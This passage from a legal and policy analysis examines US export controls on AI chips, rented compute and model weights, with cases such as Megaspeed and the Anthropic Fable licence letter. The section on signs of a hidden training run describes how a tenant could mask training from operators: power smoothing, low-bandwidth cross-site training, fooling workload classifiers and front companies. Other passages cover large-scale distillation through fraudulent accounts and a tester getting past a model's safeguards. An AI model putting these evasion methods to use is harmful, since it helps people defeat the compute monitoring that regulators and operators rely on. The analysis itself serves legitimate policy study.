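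The grace period does not obviously help customers who only reserved capacity. On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS released the rule, Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Chinese companies had asked operators to reserve chips for them. A contract signed that week for access from December would not mean the data centre was "already providing" computing power when the rule appeared.

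### The 50 per cent reading

In the preamble to the November rule, BIS claims that the older headquarters-based requirement, in section 744.23, has always covered some remote users. BIS considers chips to be "for" a D:5 company if that company buys them directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than 50 per cent of a data centre's total computing power. It advises violators to disclose their violations voluntarily.

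The two tests can produce different results because one measures an amount and the other a share. The table does not account for the separate licence requirement for countries such as Malaysia.

| H200s rented by a Chinese laboratory | More than 12 million TPP (section 744.24) | More than half of capacity (BIS's reading of section 744.23) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 1,000 at one site | Yes | Yes |
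| 700 of 700 at one site | No | Yes |
| 600 of 600 and 400 of 400 at linked sites | Yes | Yes |
| 600 of 600 and 400 of 400 at unlinked sites | No | Yes |
| 1,000 of 10,000 at one site | Yes | No |
| 300 of 1,000 at one site | No | No |

Staying below 12 million TPP therefore protects a supplier only if the laboratory is a minority tenant. As BIS reads the rule, even 60 chips in a data centre with 100 could have been for the laboratory.

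The reading has some support in the text, since goods can be "for" someone who never takes delivery. But BIS's conduct is hard to reconcile with the claim that this was always the rule. In its May 2025 policy statement, BIS said that supplying a cloud provider that would train models for D:5 companies might need a licence if the supplier knew of a military-intelligence or weapons use. If section 744.23 already covered every sale to a provider with one dominant Chinese tenant, BIS would not have needed that limited warning for such a provider.

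The dispute matters for past shipments because the government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty. A reseller that supplied a cluster for an exclusive Chinese tenant in January 2024 could face a claim until January 2029. It could argue, as Exxon did successfully against the Treasury, that the government had not given fair notice that the rules prohibited its conduct. A reseller considering voluntary disclosure must therefore decide whether to admit a violation when a court might later find that there was none.

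### Whether BIS had the power

ECRA authorises controls on the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. BIS's best argument is that ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user, so nothing has to move. When an operator that has been serving Malaysian hospitals gives the Beijing laboratory the logins to its whole cluster, both the user and the use of the H200s appear to change.

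Opponents can reply that the operator remains the end user, because it owns the machines and uses them to sell computing services. On this view, the laboratory buys a service, which is not an item. Congress let BIS control some services, but the relevant provisions cover Americans' activities connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or foreign military intelligence. Congress would have had little reason to list those activities if BIS could already regulate ordinary computing services that a Malaysian company sells to a Chinese one.

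Who counts as the end user may depend on the kind of rental. A tenant that rents entire servers for a year and installs its own software looks much like an end user of the chips. If a tenant instead submits occasional jobs to a shared system and never knows which machine ran them, the operator has a better claim to be the end user. The statutory argument for section 744.24 is strongest for the arrangement in the Johor case and weakest for ordinary cloud computing.

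Opponents also rely on the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted technology. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not acted by mid-November. BIS supported the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed new powers. But an agency may support a bill simply to remove doubt, and courts generally treat unenacted bills as weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. The provisions on overseas data centres that the White House has added to the defence bill could settle the question sooner.

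BIS can no longer rely on *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it early and held it consistently. BIS would have difficulty claiming consistency because it gave the opposite advice for years.

But *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies, and 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts decisions under ECRA from that Act's provisions on rule-making and judicial review. A cloud provider that sues BIS directly must therefore show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers, which FedEx failed to do. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that such claims rarely succeed.

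A criminal defendant would have a better chance, because a court cannot convict someone of violating a rule that the statute does not authorise. The judge would have to decide what "end use" and "end user" mean, and a defendant could argue that any real ambiguity should favour him. An operator may not want to risk prison to get that ruling, so the question could remain unsettled for years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can avoid much of the problem by attaching conditions to export licences. Under its January 2026 policy for sending H200-class chips to China, it requires recipients to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. It could impose similar conditions on most shipments to Malaysia, which now need a licence. A ruling against section 744.24 would matter most for chips that suppliers had already sent abroad without a licence, and for countries where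 most buyers still don't need one.

### Signs of a hidden training run

Section 744.24 requires the authorities to learn who has access to the chips and how much computing power those users have. The recommender exception requires them to learn what the users do with it as well. The authorities cannot learn all three from a single measurement.

Customer checks are the only routine source of evidence about a tenant's identity. An operator can compare the tenant's ownership records with the source of its payments, the people who negotiate the contract and where its engineers log in from. These checks may also reveal the tenant's purpose, for example if a proposal describes the model. A careful front company can defeat many of them by hiring local staff, paying from a Singapore bank and routing logins through a local server. The checks work better when the tenant is implausibly small for its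 contract. A company with two employees and a contract for 1,000 H200s ought to prompt questions even if the passports and bank accounts are in order.

Electricity use shows whether the machines are working. The Johor cluster would draw about 1.5 megawatts at full load, so a meter could expose an operator that falsely claimed most of its chips were idle. Power use can also suggest what kind of work the chips are doing. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse and colleagues, including engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explain that chips training one large model calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the whole installation's power demand rises and falls with each step. Demand from a service answering users' questions is less regular and tends to follow customers' daily activity.

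Those swings can damage electrical equipment, so the same engineers propose ways to smooth them, including batteries and extra calculations during the pauses. An operator may therefore remove the signal for reasons unrelated to export control. The same methods can also be used to hide training deliberately, though they waste some electricity.

Network traffic also indicates how chips are being used, because large training runs produce heavy, repeated exchanges among all the machines involved. An operator can measure the volume of data passing between servers without reading it. If the laboratory divided its 1,000 chips between two sites and trained a 70-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, each site might have to send the other 140 gigabytes of corrections at every step. With 4 million tokens per step, a step would take just over four seconds, so the connection would have to carry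 about 260 gigabits per second in each direction, which would be hard for the operator to miss.

Newer training methods make joint training across sites harder to detect. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard and colleagues at Google trained models with billions of parameters across separate groups of chips and reported similar quality with about one-hundredth of the usual bandwidth. At that ratio, the traffic between the two sites would fall to about 2.6 gigabits per second, which could pass for routine file copying. Their models were much smaller than 70 billion parameters, so the laboratory might not get the same saving. Still, the experiment shows that low traffic between two sites is weak evidence against joint training.

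An operator can also run a workload classifier, a program that infers the type of job from measurements such as power draw, memory use and traffic between chips. It can often distinguish training from answering questions because training requires extra calculations to adjust the weights. The two are harder to tell apart when a laboratory trains a model by trial and error, because the model then spends much of its time producing answers for another program to grade. Some recommender systems are also hard to classify because they use the same basic architecture as chatbots.

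Even a perfect classifier could show only that the tenant in Johor is training a language model, not that the tenant works for a laboratory in Beijing or that the model has a military purpose. A real classifier might also perform well on ordinary customers but badly on one who has studied how to fool it. Classifiers may be most useful for checking compliance with the recommender exception, where a tenant has already promised BIS that it is doing only one kind of work. Signs of language-model training would contradict that promise, whoever the tenant was.

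Closer monitoring reduces the privacy of honest customers. A drug company may not want its cloud provider to record what kind of model it is training, and some providers sell encrypted systems that prevent them from seeing what their customers run. Total power and network use reveal less about a customer's work, so a provider could begin by monitoring those and ask for more information only when they conflict with the customer's description of its work.

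### Megaspeed and Chinese-owned American suppliers

Investigators of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Washington blacklisted in November 2026, need to distinguish where its chips are from how they are used. The Justice Department is investigating claims that the company obtained chips for use in China in violation of export rules. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Before the blacklisting, it told reporters that it had cooperated with BIS inspections and hired an American law firm to inventory all its processors.

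An accurate inventory could show that no chip had gone to China, but not who was using the chips. Who used them may not have mattered legally when Megaspeed signed its contracts, because serving a Chinese customer from Malaysia was apparently lawful under BIS's old advice. The government would have to prove that the hardware had moved, that someone had lied to obtain it, or that BIS's 50 per cent reading was correct and applied to Megaspeed's suppliers. It did not need to prove any of these to blacklist the company.

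The case attracted much more attention in November after the New York Times reported on a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing denies this, and the Justice Department says it has reached no conclusion. Even if true, the allegation would not show where Megaspeed's chips went or who used them.

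Trade records give a better idea of the scale. A New York Times analysis, described in Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*, found that the Californian company Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of this was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, sent to Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, Aolani. If each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, the two companies received about 60,000 chips. If all were B200s, their combined TPP would be about 2.2 billion, or 180 times the new threshold. Attack of the Fanboy's *Is Nvidia selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in California?* reports that both companies provide cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance, but not how many of the chips those customers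 used.

Aivres was called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, but changed its name after the United States blacklisted companies in the parent's group in 2023. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist. It is one of two Chinese-owned companies in California that CBS News identified in November 2026 as having privileged access to Nvidia's best chips.

The other, RiCloud AI in San Jose, belongs to a company in Shenzhen. Nvidia made RiCloud a partner about ten weeks after RiCloud was created. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, for $120 million, to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. Each server holds eight chips, so the lease covers 2,400 chips. Even counting each chip at only the B200's TPP, the total is about 86 million TPP, or seven times the threshold. A supplier following BIS's know-your-customer guidance would ask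 who was going to use the chips, although a drinks importer may enter a new business. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

Section 744.24 may not apply to RiCloud's lease. It counts the computing power that a data centre provides to D:5 companies, but in this lease the D:5 company is the landlord. And if the servers stay in California, there is no export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country that could require a licence. Nvidia classifies its sales to RiCloud as American sales in its filings. If a Beijing laboratory rented the servers in San Jose through a front, it would have the same computing power as if it rented them in Johor, but the new rule would not clearly require anyone to get a licence.

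If RiCloud sent the servers to its own branch in Malaysia, the shipment would need a licence under section 744.23, regardless of the number of chips or the purpose of the branch, because RiCloud's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The new licence requirement for Malaysia exempts recipients with headquarters in the United States, which, read literally, could include RiCloud because it is run from San Jose. An exporter that checked only the address on RiCloud's letterhead would therefore miss the section 744.23 requirement. The Asian Age's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* reports that layers of ownership have made it difficult to establish how many sensitive chips reach Chinese users.

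## Moving model weights abroad

After three months of training, the laboratory in the Johor case downloads its model to Beijing. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes and downloads in less than two minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A model with a trillion parameters would take less than half an hour.

Under a completion rule, the authorities could do little in this case. An inventory in Johor would show nothing missing. A court could order the laboratory to delete its copy but could not be sure there were no others. A fine might deter other laboratories, but it would not take the model away from this one.

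The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that thieves could copy weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. It said the bureau chose to control the weights instead of the code around them because model architectures are often public, or are easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train.

### The 2025 control on weights

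That rule created classification 4E091, the one capability trigger BIS has written for weights. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not published the weights. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, and King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that BIS would presume denial unless the recipient was headquartered in a favoured country. Companies from those countries could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them outside Macau and the D:5 countries, under prescribed security conditions. BIS also exempted disclosures to their permanent employees, so a Chinese engineer at a San Francisco laboratory could have kept working on its models.

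The control did not cover open weights, which anyone can download. It also excluded closed weights less powerful than the best open ones, because a foreign buyer could already get something better for free. Publishing a stronger open model would therefore have exempted every closed model weaker than it. King & Spalding knew of no open model above 10²⁶ operations in January 2025, so this second exclusion had no immediate effect.

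The control also applied to weights trained abroad on controlled chips, or modified by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) or quantization (storing the numbers less precisely to save space). It would still not have applied to the Johor model, whose training took about 3 per cent of the number of operations required for the control to apply.

An official would have found this threshold harder to check than a chip's. Anyone holding a weights file can count the parameters, but the file does not record how much text the developer trained the model on. By the rule of thumb for training, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. If the developer stopped at 10 trillion, the file would be the same size but fall outside the control. To tell the two cases apart, an official would need records from the developer or its data centre.

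BIS never enforced 4E091. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the May 2025 press release announcing the planned rescission was itself a rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster points out, although several commentators treated the rescission as finished in 2025.

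### What remains

An American developer's weights are probably still subject to the EAR, as technology or software of American origin. But weights without an entry on the Commerce Control List generally need a licence only for export to a comprehensively sanctioned country such as Iran, or when an end-use or end-user control applies. A developer must apply for a licence under section 744.22 if it knows a Chinese military-intelligence agency will use its weights, but it probably needs none to sell the same file to an online retailer in Beijing.

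For weights that stay in the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" to a foreign person. Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange.

The deemed-export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but excludes object code, the version that a machine runs. A weights file resembles object code because nobody can read it. In 2025, BIS avoided this problem by listing weights as technology under entry 4E091, where the E denotes technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also treats weights as technology. That is the more natural reading, but with the entry gone, a developer could argue that showing weights to a foreign employee in California releases nothing that the rule covers.

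Technology and most software are not subject to the EAR once they are published. Under section 734.7, material is published when it is made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, for example on an open website. While 4E091 was in the regulations, a developer therefore needed a licence to send its weights to a bank in Brazil but could post them online without one, even though Chinese military engineers could then download them. The developer's purpose in posting them did not matter. The exclusion protects free access to information and avoids requiring licences for material that is already public. But it also leaves the publication of weights unregulated, and publication is the hardest kind of transfer to undo.

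Encryption changes when a transfer counts as an export. Under section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an adequate standard protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country or Russia. The data must stay encrypted from sender to recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it. For example, an American developer that keeps an encrypted backup of its weights on a rented server in Frankfurt and the only key in San Francisco has not exported the weights.

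Section 734.19 requires the same authorisation for handing over "access information", such as a decryption key or a password, as for transferring the technology itself, if the person knows that an unauthorised release will result. The trigger is knowledge, and it applies just before the transfer is complete. A manager needs a licence to send the Frankfurt key to a contact in Chinese military intelligence, even though no one has decrypted the weights yet. If the contact works for the Beijing retailer, the manager probably doesn't need one, because the weights themselves could go there without a licence.

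These provisions suit storing weights better than using them. A developer that runs its model in a foreign data centre must ordinarily decrypt the weights there, because the chips can't process them in encrypted form, and whoever controls the machines may be able to copy them.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model, on 9 June 2026. The company had held Mythos back from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

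Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required an individual licence before any export, reexport or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

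Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the ECRA provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows is-informed letters based on the risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

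The letter named two products, and the trigger was an official's judgement of risk. It set no technical threshold, and neither ground required proof that Anthropic or any particular user meant to help a foreign army.

The government could have been trying to control any of three things, which Rozenshtein separates.

| What the government controls | What would count as the export | Main difficulty |
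|---|---|---|
| The weights | Sending the file abroad, or revealing it to a foreign employee | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Giving a foreign person information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Officials must identify the answers and the item |
| Access to the running model | Letting a foreign person submit questions | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

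The letter named the models, so it fits the last row best. In its 2025 rule, BIS had deliberately imposed no new restrictions on that kind of access, in which people use advanced models through apps or programming interfaces.

### Access and potential access

The critics mainly argue that a user who receives an answer has not received the model. Harvard Law Review relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that glimpsing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

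BIS's own advice supports the critics. After its 2009 opinion on rented computing power, it issued two more on remote access, in 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The firm also observes that the EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was required.

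Commerce's best textual argument relies on the models' output. If Fable wrote a working program for breaking into a foreign network, that output might itself be technology needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools, and the user would clearly have received it. But most users don't request such output, so the argument supports a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic could not reliably block the dangerous output.

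The two sides disagreed about that. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had got around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the tester's method was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies this as an argument about incremental risk, under which a control makes sense only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do. The withdrawn entry for weights had applied a version of that test by excluding models weaker than the best open one.

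Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, because so many people used Fable. That seems doubtful, since the millions of people who could buy access to the model could not obtain a copy and pass it on.

### Distillation

A second argument for treating access as a release is that users can copy some of a model's skill without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of prompts and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can take much less computing power than training the original model did, so a threshold based on training operations may not cover the new model.

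In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At 1,000 tokens an answer, that would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text in a 15-trillion-token training run. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but enough to train an existing model to imitate how another one writes code or works through a problem.

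Harvard Law Review replies with an analogy to object code. The EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with much effort. If the possibility of reconstruction does not create a release, the possibility of distillation should not either. The analogy is good but limited, because sending object code out of the country is still an export.

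A more practical objection is that nobody could say when the release took place. One answer reveals almost nothing about the model, and 16 million may reveal a good deal, but no particular answer completes the transfer. A rule against opening accounts under false names to copy a model would avoid this problem because it could apply to the first account. The letter instead excluded every foreign user, including those who did not intend to copy anything.

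It is also uncertain whether distillation worried the government at all. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

### The case for acting first

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. Export law has always covered intangible technology, and if officials believed that a flaw could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export before settling the technical argument. Hoefer adds that nobody can "un-export" a capability, so waiting for proof that a model offers something new may mean waiting too long.

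The order's worldwide scope can also be defended, because a control limited to users in China would be easy to evade with a login from Singapore, as the shell company in the Johor case shows. Mayer Brown considers a worldwide requirement under section 744.22 unprecedented, because the section concerns particular countries, but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk some basis in fact.

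Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses models, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, had not formally approved the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to.

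The argument from irreversibility is strongest for weights, but the letter had little need to mention them because Anthropic was not giving them to its customers. A company can withdraw access to a model at any time. The user keeps what they have already learned but gets no further answers. A short suspension while officials tested the safeguards would therefore be easier to defend than an open-ended ban. But the restriction applied "until further notice", and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

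Another weakness is that the order applied to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* accepts that is-informed letters are a familiar tool but finds it unclear why the government singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Commerce could have published a technical standard instead. Mayer Brown suggests classification 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS has not yet placed on the main list. With that classification, every developer would have known which abilities required a licence.

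### The end of the ban and the lawsuit

The ban lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He had concluded that suitable safeguards against diversion were in place, and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and future releases (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

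By then one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, had sued in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers, and part of its development team works in Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion's suit, filed on 23 June, asked the court to set the order aside, and that the company planned to seek a preliminary injunction against its enforcement. Anthropic did not join the case.

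Legion argues that the letter exceeded the government's powers under ECRA. It also argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which the president may not block under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The second argument has an obvious weakness, because the letter did not rely on that act. To win on the first, Legion must overcome the restrictions on judicial review that also protect the November rule.

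No outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December 2026. The government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide because Fable 5 is available again. Legion can answer that stopping the conduct does not normally end a lawsuit if the defendant remains free to resume it. Kessler strengthened that argument in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

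### Prosecuting the thief

A person who steals weights can go to prison whether or not the EAR list them. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences for knowingly taking, copying, downloading or transmitting a trade secret without authorisation. Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) requires the person to intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agent, and carries up to 15 years in prison. Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) requires the person to intend to benefit someone other than the owner and to intend or know that the offence will harm the owner. It carries up to 10 years.

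Weights that a developer keeps closed should qualify as a trade secret if the developer has taken reasonable measures to protect them and they have value because others lack them. The statute sets no minimum number of training operations. Liability depends on the thief's purpose, and the statute also punishes attempts and conspiracies.

A person can be guilty of attempting to steal a trade secret even if the information was not a trade secret. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), Kai-Lo Hsu was accused of trying to buy the process for making Taxol, a cancer drug, for a Taiwanese company through a broker who was actually an FBI agent. His lawyers demanded the full documents he had seen at a meeting, so that they could argue that the documents contained no trade secrets and that he had attempted something impossible. The Third Circuit rejected impossibility as a defence to attempt or conspiracy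 under the Act. Prosecutors had to prove that Hsu believed the information was a trade secret, but not that it was one.

Under that ruling, an undercover agent could offer a buyer a disk full of random numbers and call it the weights of a leading American model. If the buyer believed the agent and tried to obtain it, he could be guilty of an attempt, even though the disk held no capability to transfer. The ruling also means that a developer would not have to produce its real weights in court.

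The most important AI case under the Act so far is *United States v. Linwei Ding*. Ding was a software engineer at Google who, according to the indictment, began uploading company files to his personal account in May 2022. He first pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. While still at Google, he discussed a senior post with one Chinese technology company and founded another. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models. They were instructions for building such a system, and the charges did not concern model weights.

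Google noticed some uploads in December 2023 and asked Ding about them. He signed a statement that he had deleted any company information in his possession, but did not mention that he had earlier uploaded more than 1,000 other files. Google found those files only after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own firm. Google could not rely on his apparent cooperation or signed statement to establish how many copies existed.

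In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyers had argued that information available to thousands of Google employees could not be secret. Someone accused of stealing model weights could raise the same defence if the developer let most of its staff copy them.

The prosecutors needed more than the copying to prove espionage, so they also relied on Ding's application to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai authorities, in which he wrote of helping China to match international standards in computing infrastructure. The theft charges could succeed without such evidence, because section 1832 does not require a link to a foreign government.

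The Act does not help when the owner of the weights agrees to the transfer. The model in Johor belongs to the laboratory that trained it, so the September download is not theft. An American developer that sells its own weights to the Beijing retailer also commits no theft, and since November 2026 it probably needs no licence.

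## Arms treaties and other countries' export laws

Few governments outside the United States have written rules for model weights. But governments have long regulated chemicals, germs, uranium and rockets, which also have both peaceful and military uses, and have chosen different triggers for them.

### Chemicals and germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

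Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into both ink and mustard gas. A factory that holds ten tonnes for a mustard gas programme already has a chemical weapon, even if it has not made any gas, whereas the same stock held to supply pen makers is an industrial chemical. If a factory claims to be making ink but holds a century's supply, the quantity is evidence against that claim.

The Convention also contains lists and thresholds, but they mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. A government must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year, whatever the plant is for. Chlorine is on none of the lists because it is widely used to treat water. International investigators nevertheless concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had used it as a chemical weapon at Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

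The criterion's breadth became a problem in an American criminal case, *Bond v. United States* (2014). After Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, discovered that her husband had made her best friend pregnant, she spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out the Convention, which copies its definition of a chemical weapon. Her purpose was not peaceful, so on a literal reading she had used one, and she received six years in prison.

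The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The majority held that Congress had not clearly intended to cover a local assault. It observed that, under the government's reading, a parent with a bottle of vinegar would possess a chemical weapon as soon as he considered poisoning the family goldfish. Three justices thought the statute did cover Bond but was unconstitutional as applied to her. A rule based on purpose can apply to almost any object, so a drafter who uses one for AI chips needs another limit, such as a minimum quantity, to exclude trivial cases.

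The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 follows the same approach. Article I bars states from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax but could hardly justify a hundred kilograms. The Convention has no inspectorate to check compliance, and negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001.

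Article I also bans weapons and equipment "designed to use" such agents for hostile purposes, without repeating the exception for protective work. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to study the threat. American officials considered the work lawful because its aim was defensive. Critics replied that the exception for protective work covers germs but not bombs. The bomblet's legality depends on whether "designed" refers to what it could do or to why the CIA built it.

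### "Manufacture" of a nuclear weapon

Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them but does not define "manufacture". During the negotiations, the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, warned that a ban on only the final act of manufacture would apply late in a long chain of decisions.

In July 1968 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the American interpretation of "manufacture". He declined to give a complete definition, but told the senators that facts indicating a purpose of acquiring a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". Building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would making components usable only in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not, provided international inspectors had access.

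The law professor Daniel Joyner argues for a narrower reading, in which a state manufactures a weapon only when it physically builds a device or its components. The text partly supports him, because in ordinary English planning a bomb is not manufacturing one. One government's statement to its own legislature also cannot bind the other parties. But his reading would let a state finish its designs and tests lawfully, leaving inspectors very little time to act after the breach.

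In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on work relevant to a nuclear explosive. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. The purpose of the studies points to a breach under Foster's test, but there was probably none under Joyner's. The US State Department accused Iran of violating Article II in 2005, but no international court has settled the question.

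IAEA inspectors try to detect the disappearance of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out a bomb. As in the chemical treaty, a breach depends largely on purpose, but inspectors use quantity, which is easier to measure, to decide where to look.

### The missile line

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments founded in 1987, uses a capability trigger for its strictest control. It is an understanding among supplier countries rather than a treaty, and each member applies it through its own export law. Members must normally refuse to export any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The guidelines apply this rule "regardless of purpose", so a rocket for launching weather satellites is as restricted as a ballistic missile. The founders chose 500 kilograms because a crude nuclear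 warhead weighs about that much.

Manufacturers designed missiles to stay just under the regime's limits, as Nvidia later did with its A800 and H20 chips under US export rules. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with an advertised range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. India and Russia limited the range of their jointly built BrahMos missile to 290 kilometres until India joined the regime in 2016. A missile can often trade payload for range, so members must assess how far it could fly with a lighter payload as well as its advertised range.

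The line also treated large, slow surveillance drones like cruise missiles. In 2020 the United States announced, without its partners' agreement, that it would consider exports of drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour under the laxer rules for less capable systems. Governments can still exercise political judgement under a capability threshold, because they can reinterpret the number when it blocks a sale they want to make.

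### A proposed treaty on training runs

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty also uses a capability trigger. Scher and colleagues drafted it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and submit to monitoring of them. Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ operations. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring.

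The Johor cluster is more than 60 times that size, so its owner would have to register it in April. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, the training run would cross 10²² operations after about seven hours and 10²⁴ after 29 days, around the end of June. By August it would have performed three times the permitted number. These rules would apply whatever the laboratory's purpose. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods let a developer achieve more with the same number of operations.

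The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and former politicians launched at the United Nations in September 2025, instead urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit. It set no limit on computing power. Neither document binds any state.

### The European Union

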